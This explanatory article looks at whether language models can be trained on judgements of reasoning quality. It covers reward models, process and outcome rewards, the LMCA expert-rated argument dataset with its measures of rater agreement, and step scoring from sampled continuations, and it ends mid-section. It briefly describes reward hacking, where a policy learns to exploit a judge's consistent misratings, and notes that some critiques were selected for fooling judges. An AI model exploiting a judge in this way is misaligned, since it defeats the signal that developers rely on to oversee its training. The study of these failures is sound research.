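# Can a language model be trained on judgements of reasoning quality?

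## What does it mean to train a model on judgements of reasoning?

Training a language model, an AI system that produces text, on judgements of reasoning means having a person or a second model read its reasoning and score how good it is. Developers then use the scores to adjust the model so that it writes more of what scores well. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from a simpler method, in which a program checks only the final answer. That method needs an answer to check against. Nobody has one at the time of training for questions such as whether a treaty will hold, whether an objection to a moral theory succeeds, or whether a plan for controlling a powerful AI system is adequate. For these questions, a judgement of the reasoning may be the best thing available to train on.

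Reliable judgements of reasoning are hard to collect because non-experts can mistake fluent nonsense for a good argument, and experts are scarce and slow. Language models can make the same mistake. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers tested the language model Qwen 3.6-27B on critiques from LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of arguments with expert ratings). Before any training on such ratings, the model gave at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29% of the 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or below. It did so for 10% of equally bad critiques written by people. The comparison is a little unfair because other judge models had helped select the model-written critiques, which favours critiques that fool judges. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) reports that an expert needs 5 to 15 minutes to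 rate a critique, even when the texts are short. At ten minutes each, ten thousand ratings would take nearly 1,700 hours.

### Sound reasoning and correct conclusions

Good reasoning and correct conclusions usually go together, but either can occur without the other. Suppose a theatre has 25 rows of 12 seats and 40 seats are empty. A model calculates the size of the audience by writing 25 × 12 = 290 and then 290 − 40 = 260. The first result is ten too low and the second subtraction is off by ten in the other direction, so the model reaches the right answer, 260, through two wrong steps. Now suppose a forecaster is asked whether a bill will pass. She finds that 18 of the last 20 similar bills failed, looks for a relevant difference in this one, finds none, and puts the chance at 10%. The bill passes. Her reasoning was sensible, but on this one outcome she scores worse than a colleague who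 said 90% because he liked the sponsor. A training method that rewards only results would reinforce the reasoning in the theatre calculation and discourage the forecaster's.

Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, measured how often models reach a correct answer through bad steps. They gave 150 mathematics problems to 14 models and collected 2,100 traces. A trace, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Of the 996 traces that ended in the correct answer, 66 (6.63%) had a process score of 3 or less on a scale from 0 to 10. They call these 66 traces lucky guesses.

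Gemini-3-Pro marks each step as valid or invalid, using a short human-written list of the assertions that a solution requires. The starting score is the share of valid steps times ten. A formula then subtracts up to 3 points if the number of steps differs from the reference and up to 5 for the first error, with larger deductions for earlier errors. A trace with no invalid steps therefore cannot score below 7, so each of the 66 contained at least one step that Gemini-3-Pro marked as invalid. But a five-step trace whose only error is in its first step starts at 8 and loses 5, and its score of 3 makes it a lucky guess even though four of its five steps are valid. The scores correlated with human scores at 0.64, so 66 is a rough count.

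*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied a stricter standard and found unsound reasoning behind a much larger share of correct answers. Mathematics graduate students checked competition solutions by two models of that year, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. A solution counted as sound only if every step followed from what came before. Of 117 correct answers, 49.6% rested on sound reasoning. None of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems did. The models and problems also differed from those of Zheng and colleagues, so nobody can say how much each change contributed to the difference between 7% and 50%.

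People and models also find it easier to agree that an answer is wrong than to agree on what went wrong. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) compared a model's verdicts on 179 solutions to mathematical word problems with those of native speakers of eleven languages. They agreed almost perfectly on whether the answer was correct, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.932 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). Kappa was only 0.093 on whether a wrong solution had noticed a necessary detail and then dropped or misused it. Most of that gap came from differences in the instructions. When the model received the same wording as the people, its agreement with a second round of human raters rose from 0.147 to 0.636, close to the 0.659 between the two human rounds. Low agreement may therefore reflect a vague or mismatched question more than an incapable rater.

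### Three senses of "rationality"

People who want models to reason better often say they want them to be more rational. "Rational" can mean making valid inferences, holding coherent and calibrated beliefs, or judging well which considerations matter, and a rater needs different knowledge to assess each.

An argument is valid if, necessarily, its conclusion is true whenever its premises are. Cooper and colleagues give an example with characters from P. G. Wodehouse: one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. A reader who knows nothing about the characters can see that the conclusion follows. In ordinary arguments, writers leave premises out. "The patient has kidney failure, so halve the dose" is a good inference only if the kidneys clear the drug, so a rater needs some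 medical knowledge to judge it.

A model's degrees of confidence are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. For example, it should consider A at least as likely as A and B both being true (P(A) ≥ P(A and B)). *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) tests models on constraints like this by asking separate copies of a model for the two probabilities and comparing the answers. A forecaster is calibrated if the things she gives a 70% chance turn out true about 70% of the time. A program can check coherence without knowing anything about A or B, and checking calibration requires only a record of what happened. Neither guarantees much by itself. For instance, a model that answered 50% to both questions would pass the coherence test above, whatever A and B were.

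Judgement about what matters is harder to define. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Bob can object that the theory fails when the amounts of well-being are infinite, or that it conflicts with common moral intuitions in cases such as the trolley problem. Cooper and colleagues, who give this example, note that the first objection is hard to dispute but nearly irrelevant if Alice has limited her theory to finite cases. The second is more central, although it always rests on intuitions that somebody may not share. To rank the two, a rater has to know what the theory is for, which objections its defenders have already answered, and what Alice's version leaves out.

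Weighing considerations therefore seems to need the most knowledge of the subject. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking* makes a related distinction between formal methods, which concentrate on deductive validity and truth, and critical thinking, which may also assess a statement's usefulness or rhetorical value. The philosopher of education John McPeck went further and denied that there is a general skill of critical thinking. *The Viability of General Critical Thinking Instruction* quotes him as saying, "Thinking is always thinking about X." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking* treats the existence of such a general skill as a controversy in the field. If McPeck's view carries over to models, training a model on ratings of ethics arguments should do little to improve its reasoning about arms control, and every field would need its own expert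 raters.

### From a judgement to a reward

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model examples of a task done well and adjusts its parameters to make similar outputs more likely. When the examples come from another model, usually a stronger one, the procedure is called distillation. The model that produces the examples is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. The examples can themselves be judgements. Zheng and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro label the steps of some 33,000 traces as valid or invalid and trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to predict the labels. The student's scores correlated with human scores at 0.60, compared with 0.64 for the teacher's.

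In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own attempts instead of copying examples. Each attempt gets a number called the reward, and training makes attempts with high rewards more likely. A verifiable reward is one that a program computes by checking the answer against a known solution or with a test or proof checker. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, stresses that nobody has to show how to reach an answer as long as a right one can be recognised.

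Rewards also differ in whether they score the final answer or each step. An outcome reward is 1 if the checker accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. A process reward is a sum over steps, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, in which each term scores one step given the question and the steps so far. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), outcome rewards are easy to obtain where a checker exists but do not indicate which step caused a failure. Process rewards help locate that step, but they are harder to collect and easier to exploit.

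To train on judgements, developers put a judge where the checking program would be. The model in training, called the policy, receives a question and writes several answers with their reasoning. The judge, a model that reads a piece of reasoning and rates it, gives each answer a number. The number becomes the reward, and a judge used in this way is a reward model. Training then changes the policy so as to raise the reward it can expect on average. In one widely used method, which Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, the computer takes the answers to one question as a group, subtracts the group's mean rating from each rating and divides by the standard deviation:

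advantage of answer *i* = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*) / standard deviation of *r*

If the judge rates four answers at 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the mean is 0.4, the standard deviation is about 0.14, and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The update makes the lowest-rated answer less likely and the highest-rated one more likely. Adding 0.3 to all four ratings would not change the advantages, so it doesn't matter if the judge rates every answer to a question too high or too low by the same amount. But if it rates a worse answer above a better one, the update favours the worse answer.

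Human judgements can enter this process in three places. First, raters can assess a batch of answers, and developers can fine-tune the policy on the best of them. Second, experts can rate hundreds of answers to train a judge, a model that learns to predict their ratings and can then rate any number of answers. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* takes this route with Qwen 3.6-27B, partly because experts find it much easier to say whether a critique is good than to write out exemplary reasoning about it. The paper leaves the use of its judge as a reward to later work. Third, people can rate the policy's own answers during training, and their ratings serve directly as the reward. Yang and colleagues point out that this becomes more expensive as traces grow longer, and that on tasks near or beyond the limit of expert ability, the raters may themselves need a model's help to find the errors.

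A bad training example is only one among many, but a judge that consistently misjudges a certain kind of answer will repeat the mistake every time that kind appears. The policy can then learn to exploit the error, a problem known as reward hacking.

### Why people want such training

Most people who work on this want help with questions where feedback is slow or unavailable. A government that regulates a technology may wait ten years to learn whether the rules worked, and philosophers have settled few of their major debates. Cooper and colleagues call a question conceptual if it has no accessible true answer and no agreed method for finding one, but people can still make progress on it by weighing arguments. They are betting that arguments about such questions are easier to rate than conclusions. For example, two philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism can often agree that an objection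 to it is serious.

Much of the work of reducing AI risks involves questions like these, including how to govern the technology and how to keep AI systems from failing to cooperate with one another. Cooper and colleagues argue that models are typically worse at tasks whose results nobody can verify by experiment or proof, so the skills needed to manage the risks may lag behind the skills that create them. They cite a 2026 report in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that AI agents had significantly worse judgement than human experts. METR also relayed accounts of agents performing exceptionally well on problems where progress is easy to verify.

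One response is to start with work that people can check. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is most hopeful about automating the parts of alignment research (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods. The results could then help with the remaining, conceptual parts. In a reply under the essay's LessWrong copy, he adds that human evaluation has a better track record in sciences such as biology and physics than in philosophy or futurism.

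Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, are less hopeful about relying on human ratings. They focus on tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. On such tasks, they argue, a rater's approval does not show that the work is correct, and training on approval concentrates the remaining errors where raters are least likely to catch them. They give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves, without good evidence until experiments eventually corrected them. Alignment research may not be corrected in time, since an over-optimistic safety assessment can lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

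Their argument is strongest where experts share the same blind spots. It is weaker where experts rate arguments well but are scarce, or where some signal of good reasoning does not depend on experts. We therefore need evidence about where a trustworthy signal of reasoning quality can come from, and about how capable a judge must be, compared with the policy it rates, to pass that signal on.

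## How much must a person know to rate reasoning, and do experts agree?

A person can often rate an argument without knowing the answer to the question it addresses, but she does need to understand what the argument claims, check whether its steps hold, and know how an informed opponent would reply. LMCA tested how well experts can do this. They agreed with one another more than the best language model of 2025 agreed with them. But there were only six experts, one of whom rated nearly every critique, and there was no answer key to check their ratings against. Studies of untrained raters, and of problems with known answers, fill some of these gaps.

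### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

LMCA assumes that arguments about conceptual questions are easier to rate than conclusions. As evidence, Cooper and colleagues point out that people on both sides of a philosophical debate usually recognise the same arguments as important, and that textbooks mostly teach arguments. They also think context makes rating easier, because a rater who sees an argument next to the text it responds to can tell what that text's author has already conceded. One aspect of an argument, such as how central its target is, can also be easier to rate than the whole.

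The project also assumes that rating arguments well helps people reach better conclusions. Cooper and colleagues support this assumption by observing that people construct and weigh arguments when they try to settle philosophical questions. This is fairly weak support, since people can have this habit even if it is unreliable. If the assumption is false, training on the ratings might produce a model that is good at judging arguments but no better than before at working out what is true.

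Each item in LMCA pairs a position, a text that argues for something, with a critique that argues against it. Positions range from a single line to essays of many pages. Of those in the 2025 paper, 168 came from books, 108 from magazines, blogs and forums, 68 mainly from language models and 41 from volunteers' philosophy coursework. The positions cover AI safety, decision theory (the theory of rational choice), ethics, philosophy of mind and politics. According to the first release announcement, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, only a small minority of the items then concerned AI safety or decision theory, the areas the dataset's makers care about most.

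Models wrote about half of the critiques. To find difficult ones, the researchers generated many, had their best judge models rate them all, and kept those on which the judges disagreed. They added some that the judges rated highly, whether or not the judges were right, and made the final selection by hand. Except in some early ratings, the experts did not see who had written a critique, but they could often guess. Model-written critiques were disproportionately weak, while the researchers' own long critiques were almost always strong. A judge model could therefore score well on the dataset partly by recognising writing styles.

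The dataset has two versions, whose figures are easy to confuse. The version in the September 2025 paper has 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, with 1,458 ratings. The August 2026 version, which Cooper and colleagues released with their Conceptual Reasoning Index, has 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. The detailed figures on agreement come from the 2025 paper.

### The seven ratings

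The experts score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven measures. The two most important are centrality and strength. Centrality is the proportion of the position that would fail if the claims the critique attacks were false. Strength is the extent to which the critique refutes those claims.

One of the rubric's examples shows how centrality works. Suppose a position holds that X and Y are independent, that each is 50% likely, and that either is enough for Z. Z is then 75% likely. If X is false, the probability of Z drops by a third, to 50%, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique only half succeeds, lowering the probability of X to 25%, its strength is 0.5 and the probability of Z drops from 75% to 62.5%, or by a sixth. Multiplying centrality by strength also gives 1/6. The product is the fraction by which a reader who had accepted the position should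 lower her confidence in it.

Raters often divide a critique's credit differently between centrality and strength. One position in the dataset is in favour of approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like, on the ground that they need not vote strategically. The counterexample in one critique is Alice, who likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If she is sure that C will lose and fears that B will beat A, she should vote only for A, so she does have to think strategically. Emery Cooper, the dataset's main rater, gave this critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while another rater gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are nearly equal, at 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave 0.35 overall. Because such cases are common, Cooper and colleagues use only the product when they score models.

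Correctness is the share of the critique's statements that are true, weighted by how much each matters to the critique. Clarity measures how precisely a reader can tell what the critique means after some effort. Dead weight is the share of the text that contributes nothing, and the single-issue rating is 1 if the critique makes only one point. The overall rating starts as strength multiplied by centrality, and raters then adjust it for insight, clarity, errors and padding. A perfect refutation in a rambling, error-filled text may get only 0.5.

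Several rules in the rubric reduce the factual knowledge a rater needs. Raters check logical and mathematical claims as far as is practical, but check empirical claims only when that is easy. When it isn't easy, they may enter their own uninformed estimate of how likely the claim is to be true. Appeals to authority add nothing to strength. For example, a critique of dualism (the view that the mind is not physical) gets 0 for strength if its only argument is that most philosophers reject dualism.

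Another rule increases the knowledge a rater needs. A critique earns little for a point that anyone who holds the position would already have taken into account. If someone favours a policy because of one advantage, for example, replying that it could also have unspecified drawbacks earns little. To apply this rule, a rater has to know what the position's defenders usually know, so the rubric requires her to be familiar with a subject's debates even if she knows fairly little about its facts.

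### Two critiques that call for different knowledge

The argument about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, used above as an example of validity, appears in LMCA as an attempt to bridge the gap between "is" and "ought". Many philosophers hold that purely factual premises can never entail a moral conclusion. The argument is offered as a counterexample, deriving Bertie's duty to marry Madeline from two apparent facts: that Aunt Dahlia believes in this duty and that all her beliefs are true. According to one critique, the argument is valid, but its first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts (Caspar Oesterheld, Cooper and Chi Nguyen, in that order below) and Claude Opus 4, a model that Anthropic released in 2025, rated this critique as follows.

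| Dimension | Three experts | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Strength | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Clarity | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Dead weight | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Single issue | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.9 |

The critique is wrong because the first premise only reports a belief. A person who thinks there are no moral obligations can accept that Aunt Dahlia believes in one, just as an atheist can accept that his neighbour believes in God. The premise contains the word "ought", but accepting it doesn't commit anyone to an obligation. The moral content enters with the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and some of them are about what people ought to do, then people ought to do those things. Another critique in the dataset makes this point, and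 the same three experts gave it overall scores between 0.95 and 1.00.

Opus 4 nearly identified the problem. It described the is-ought gap correctly and called the first premise "grammatically descriptive", but then concluded that the premise contained a hidden moral claim. It did not check whether somebody could accept the premise and deny the "ought". Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong verdict with little reasoning. They found that adding worked examples to the prompt makes models reason more thoroughly and prevents some of these mistakes. A rater needs very little knowledge to judge this case correctly. She has to know what the gap is, which she can more or less learn from the position, and then check the premises one at a time.

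In another case the rating depends on what the rater has read. The position is that parents who use IVF (in vitro fertilisation) to select a deaf child do something morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique is based on person-affecting views, on which an act can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. Deafening the newborn makes it worse off because it would have been able to hear, whereas the selected child could never have been a hearing child, because parents who wanted one would have chosen a different embryo. If the view is right, the two acts are morally very different.

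Many people find person-affecting views intuitive, so the critique seems fairly strong at first. But philosophers have raised serious objections to these views. Some argue that a person who follows such a view can be led to a certain loss through a series of choices that the view permits (a "Dutch book"). The views also seem to imply conclusions that most people reject, for example that a couple who could have a healthy child by waiting a month, but knowingly conceive a chronically ill one now, have done nothing bad as long as that child's life is worth living. A rater who knows these objections has reason to give the critique a lower score. If she also knows how defenders of the views respond, she may raise it again. The right rating depends on which parts of the debate a reader is supposed to know already, so more knowledge doesn't simply move a rating towards a fixed correct value.

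Cooper and colleagues tried to balance how strong the critique seemed at first sight against how strong it was in light of the wider debate, and they did not always agree on how much weight to give each. They suggest that longer positions would help, because raters know what they may assume when the text sets out the background. They think this supports the claim that arguments are easier to rate in context.

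### Scoring a judge against the experts

One way to measure how well a model rates arguments is to average the squared differences between its ratings and the experts'. This measure favours models that avoid extreme ratings. Suppose every expert rating is 0 or 1 and a model picks the right end 80% of the time. If it answers 0 or 1, its mean squared error is 0.20. If it answers 0.17 or 0.83 instead, the error falls to about 0.16, although the model is no better at telling good critiques from bad ones. Only a few of the best models of 2025 had a lower squared error than a rule that gives every critique the dataset's average rating of a little over 0.3.

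The paper therefore mainly uses a weighted pairwise ranking error, here called the ranking error. It considers only the order in which a judge puts two critiques of the same position. Let *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ be the expert's overall ratings, with *r*ᵢ higher. The loss is

- 0 if the judge also rates *i* higher,
- (*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)/2 if the judge rates them equally,
- *r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ if the judge rates *j* higher.

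If the expert rated two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, a judge that rates the second higher loses 0.02, and one that rates them equally loses 0.01. (The paper's printed formula for ties uses the gap between the model's ratings, which would always be zero, but its worked example gives 0.01.) A judge that rated the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument above the good one would lose 1.00 against Cooper's ratings. This weighting makes sense because a gap of 0.02 may be noise. The losses are averaged over the pairs for each position and then over positions.

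Random ratings scored 0.173 on this measure, and GPT-5, the best model in the paper, scored 0.080. Random ratings put about half of all pairs in the wrong order, so the expert's ratings of two critiques of the same position must differ by about 0.35 on average. A judge that got every pair wrong would score about 0.35, so 0.080 is a larger error than it looks on a scale from 0 to 1.

The ranking error uses only one of the seven ratings and leaves out every position with only one critique, so the paper also uses a "custom weighted loss", which adds up the weighted differences between the judge's ratings and the expert's. The overall rating has a weight of 0.5, the product of strength and centrality 0.2, correctness and clarity 0.1 each, and dead weight and single issue 0.05 each. If the expert finds a critique too unclear, only clarity and the overall rating count. Opus 4's ratings of the bad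 Aunt Dahlia critique have a loss of 0.73 against Cooper's, with 0.45 from the overall rating, 0.18 from the product of strength and centrality, and 0.10 from correctness.

For the 2026 release the researchers switched to a simpler score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the LMCA score as the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of ratings, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relation. A judge can be generous without lowering its score. If experts rate three critiques at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and a judge gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the correlation is still 1. A higher score is better, unlike with the two losses.

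### How closely the experts agreed

Other experts independently rated parts of the dataset that Cooper had rated. Before any discussion, each expert's ratings were closer to Cooper's than those of GPT-5, the best model. On the 209 critiques Oesterheld rated, his average custom loss against Cooper's first ratings was 0.139, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5. The losses were 0.159 and 0.204 on the 127 critiques Alexander Kastner rated, and 0.151 and 0.211 on the 103 Nguyen rated. The gap was moderate, and Cooper and colleagues concluded that top models were beginning to approach expert performance.

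They then ran a more demanding test on 52 randomly chosen critiques of 19 positions. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner rated all of them, Lukas Gloor rated the first 43, and Lukas Finnveden rated the first 23. Nobody saw the others' ratings at this stage. The raters then discussed their differences for 7 to 8 hours in two meetings, and further in writing. Their instructions were to change a rating only for reasons to do with the argument itself, never just because others disagreed.

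The raters' average custom loss against the final group average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's was 0.169. On the ranking error, the raters' first ratings scored between 0.007 and 0.024 and GPT-5 scored 0.068, but the uncertainty in GPT-5's figure (±0.07) is as large as the figure. The comparison also somewhat favours the raters, because the group average includes their own final ratings but not GPT-5's.

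Some of the improvement came before the experts discussed their ratings. Cooper had already rechecked most of her ratings on these critiques without seeing the other experts' views, which reduced her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult the best judge models' ratings as she did this, but felt they helped little beyond the benefit of looking again. An expert's first rating of a critique therefore contains a good deal of error that the same expert can remove by rechecking it. Some critiques take more than 30 minutes to rate, so rechecking is slow.

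Most large disagreements came from different readings of the position or the critique, or from different views on how much detail a refutation needs. Raters also differed on correctness because they had guessed the share of true statements by eye, which was easy to fix. Strength ratings between about 0.2 and 0.8 were harder to settle on than ratings near the ends of the scale. Two experts who gave 0.5 and 0.7 sometimes found no concrete reason for the difference, but a difference between 0.01 and 0.1 usually had a specific reason.

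By the end, nearly all the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less. Three had not:

- In one case, raters read a text differently and continued to find each other's readings implausible.
- In another, they differed over the force of an intuition. The position says that lack of money leaves people free and only makes them less able to use their freedom. The critique compares a person born without legs to a person whose legs the government removes at birth, and finds it odd to call only one of them unfree to walk. The overall ratings ran from 0.35 to 0.78.
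- The last case concerned a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique objects that people have a right to choose where they live. The raters could not agree on how far anyone who makes such a proposal must already have considered this, and their overall ratings ran from 0.13 to 0.70.

Since the experts' ratings contain noise, even an ideal judge could not match them perfectly. On the 52 critiques, a judge that reproduced the final group average would still have a custom loss of 0.126 against Cooper's first ratings and 0.079 against her rechecked ones. GPT-5's loss against the first ratings was 0.206, so, roughly speaking, an ideal judge would still have more than half that loss. For the 2026 release, Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between experts that the best possible ratings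 would score about 85 on the correlation scale. At a correlation of 0.85, a judge's ratings would account for about 72% of the variation in the experts' ratings (0.85² ≈ 0.72).

### Whether agreement makes the ratings right

The estimated ceiling of 85 measures how well a judge could match these experts. It would also measure how well a judge could recognise good arguments only if the experts had no mistakes in common. If they all underrated arguments from tradition, for example, they would still agree closely and the estimated ceiling would stay high, but a model that judged those arguments fairly would lose points.

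The experts could well share mistakes. In the 2026 release, Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, so where a critique has only one rating, the "average" expert rating is almost always hers alone. The 2025 paper lists having more critiques rated twice as a goal, but the number of ratings beyond one per critique has since grown by only about a third, from 507 to 679, while the number of critiques has grown by more than half. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner also work together at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and developed the dataset as a team. Academic ethicists or political theorists might have reached other verdicts on the housing proposal.

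In the discussions, a confident colleague can also persuade people of something false, and people who have talked for eight hours may simply have learned one another's standards. Checking against models has a similar weakness. Cooper re-examined the ratings on which she differed most from the strongest judge models, which can uncover her slips but not mistakes she shares with the models.

Cooper and colleagues anticipated much of this. They keep the original whenever a rater revises a rating after discussion, so others can see what changed. The agreement they report between Cooper and individual colleagues, over hundreds of critiques, comes from ratings made before any discussion. In one case, raters disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was correct but still largely agreed on how strong the critique was, as their thesis predicts. They say differences of interpretation caused much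 more disagreement than contested conclusions and intuitions did. They accept that rating arguments is always partly subjective and that other raters might have produced different results.

These replies answer the worry about discussion fairly well. They are weaker against the worry about shared background, because similar people can make similar mistakes even when they rate independently. Settling that worry would require ratings from experts of a different kind, or arguments whose quality can be established in another way.

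### Crowds, students and logicians

Most collections of rated arguments use a much wider range of raters, who are usually less expert. Cooper and colleagues discuss crowd-rated datasets from around 2020, many of them from IBM's Project Debater. The arguments are one or two sentences long, and paid members of the public gave each one a single score or chose the better of two. Cooper and colleagues find these arguments too shallow for their purpose.

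In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 103 datasets of argument quality. Of the 85 that involved manual rating, 27 relied on crowd workers alone and 39 on raters the researchers recruited themselves. In only 13 of those 39 were all the raters experts. Agreement between raters was generally moderate. In three datasets, the researchers had excluded raters who disagreed with the others, which makes agreement look higher than it was.

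Romberg and colleagues conclude that argument quality has no single true value and that datasets should preserve each rater's view. This is convincing for some kinds of quality, such as rhetorical effectiveness, which many of the datasets measure. Rhetorical effectiveness is how well an argument persuades its audience. If that audience is the general public, an ordinary reader's reaction is part of what one wants to measure, and an expert's may be less useful. The conclusion is less convincing when raters judge whether a critique refutes a position. Most large disagreements about the LMCA arguments shrank once someone had pointed out an overlooked reading or a miscounted claim. If the raters' differences had been legitimate, most should have remained after discussion. The disagreement about freedom and the missing legs fits Romberg and colleagues' account better.

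*Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) compares experts, novices and language models, using 320 arguments rated on 15 dimensions of quality. The models rated consistently and agreed moderately well with the experts on most dimensions, and adding models to the pool of raters significantly improved overall agreement. This improvement doesn't necessarily show that the models judge quality well. A rater that always applies the same rule will raise agreement if the rule overlaps with other people's judgements, even if it is a poor rule, such as a preference for longer arguments.

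Testing whether experts are more often right requires problems with known answers. Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, collected 279 written justifications from teams that had worked on 17 problems, including syllogisms, reading comprehension and estimating the number of sweets in a jar. Raters saw a problem and two teams' justifications, and chose the better justification without being told which answer was more accurate. The 218 novices were paid online workers. The six experts had postgraduate training in logic or the psychology of reasoning, and experience grading logic coursework.

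When two answers differed in accuracy, novices chose the justification for the more accurate one 62.2% of the time and experts 74.4%, where guessing would give 50%. But the experts saw only the nine problems closest to their field. In a separate analysis of those nine, novices chose it 66% of the time and experts 76%, so the experts' training seems to add about ten percentage points. Pairs of experts also agreed more often than pairs of novices (81% against 71%).

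Novices predicted accuracy only slightly better than word count did. Across the nine problems, the share of comparisons a justification won correlated with the accuracy of its answer at 0.41 when experts chose and 0.34 when novices did, while text length alone correlated at 0.27. Experts took a median of about 14 seconds and novices 9, usually on texts they had already read in an earlier pair, and both might have done better with more time. The experts' advantage may have come partly from solving the problems themselves and then looking for the team with the right answer, which is impossible on a conceptual question.

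On one problem, the experts did worse than chance. Groups A and B have 100 members each, and 20% of group A and 60% of group B hold a flying licence. If a randomly chosen person has no licence, how likely is he to belong to group A? There are 80 people without a licence in A and 40 in B, so the answer is 80/120, or about 67%. One team reasoned this way in a few lines. Another wrote out Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, in formal notation, but applied it to someone who *does* have a licence and got 25%. Given pairs of justifications for this problem, experts chose the more accurate one 44% of the time and novices 52%. Marcoci and colleagues point out that very few teams had solved it (the average proportion correct was 7%), which left few good justifications to choose and may have made it harder for the experts to tell good from bad.

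This may be a small example of a more general limit. In mathematics, people have labelled the individual steps of model-written solutions as right or wrong, and developers have used the labels to train process reward models, which score each step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes such labels as accurate but costly and limited in scale. But an annotator who cannot follow a solution cannot reliably label its steps. In the licence problem, anyone can count the 120 people and discover the mistake. If a model wrote a critique too subtle for the LMCA experts, they might agree on a low rating, and they could not discover their mistake by counting.

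## Can ratings of reasoning steps be derived from known answers?

In mathematics, developers can rate a step of a solution without anyone reading it. They have a model finish the solution from that step several times and count how often it reaches the known answer. These ratings are noisy, and later work has had to correct them. Judge models trained on the corrected ratings find many errors in mathematical solutions but are much less reliable in science and logic.

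### From human labels to sampled continuations

The earliest step ratings came from people. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and others compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, using mathematical word problems. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and others introduced PRM800K, a dataset in which annotators marked the steps of solutions as good, neutral or bad. In *STEPWISER* (2025), Xiong, Zhao and colleagues credit this work with first showing that a judge trained on step labels can pick the best of several solutions much more reliably than one trained on final outcomes.

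The PRM800K labels were expensive and imperfect. Pisano and Navigli (2026) note in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* that up to a quarter of them could be wrong, because annotators qualified by agreeing with reference labels more than 75% of the time. Annotators also stopped at the first error in each solution, so PRM800K has no labels for steps where a solution recovers from an error. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*.

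Also in 2023, Peiyi Wang and others built a dataset called Math-Shepherd without annotators. Their method cuts a solution off after some step. A model, here called the completing model, writes N different continuations from that point, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The step's score is the share of continuations that succeed:

score = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_N) / N

Here *r*ⱼ is 1 if continuation *j* ends in the known answer and 0 otherwise. If 6 of 8 continuations reach that answer, the step scores 6/8 = 0.75. The score is a Monte Carlo estimate (an estimate from random samples) of the completing model's chance of reaching the answer from that step.

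Math-Shepherd then reduces each score to one of two labels. According to Xiong and colleagues, it labels a step good if at least one continuation succeeds and bad if none does, so steps that score 0.75 and 0.125 are both labelled good.

The method replaces human work with a lot of computing. Xiong and colleagues sampled 16 continuations from every step of solutions to 40,000 problems, which took about 14 days on eight A100 graphics processors. Liangchen Luo and others reduced the computing needed with a binary search, which tests a point in the middle of a solution and then continues in the half where the first error must be.

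### What the score measures

The score measures how useful a partial solution is to the completing model. Usefulness and correctness can come apart in both directions.

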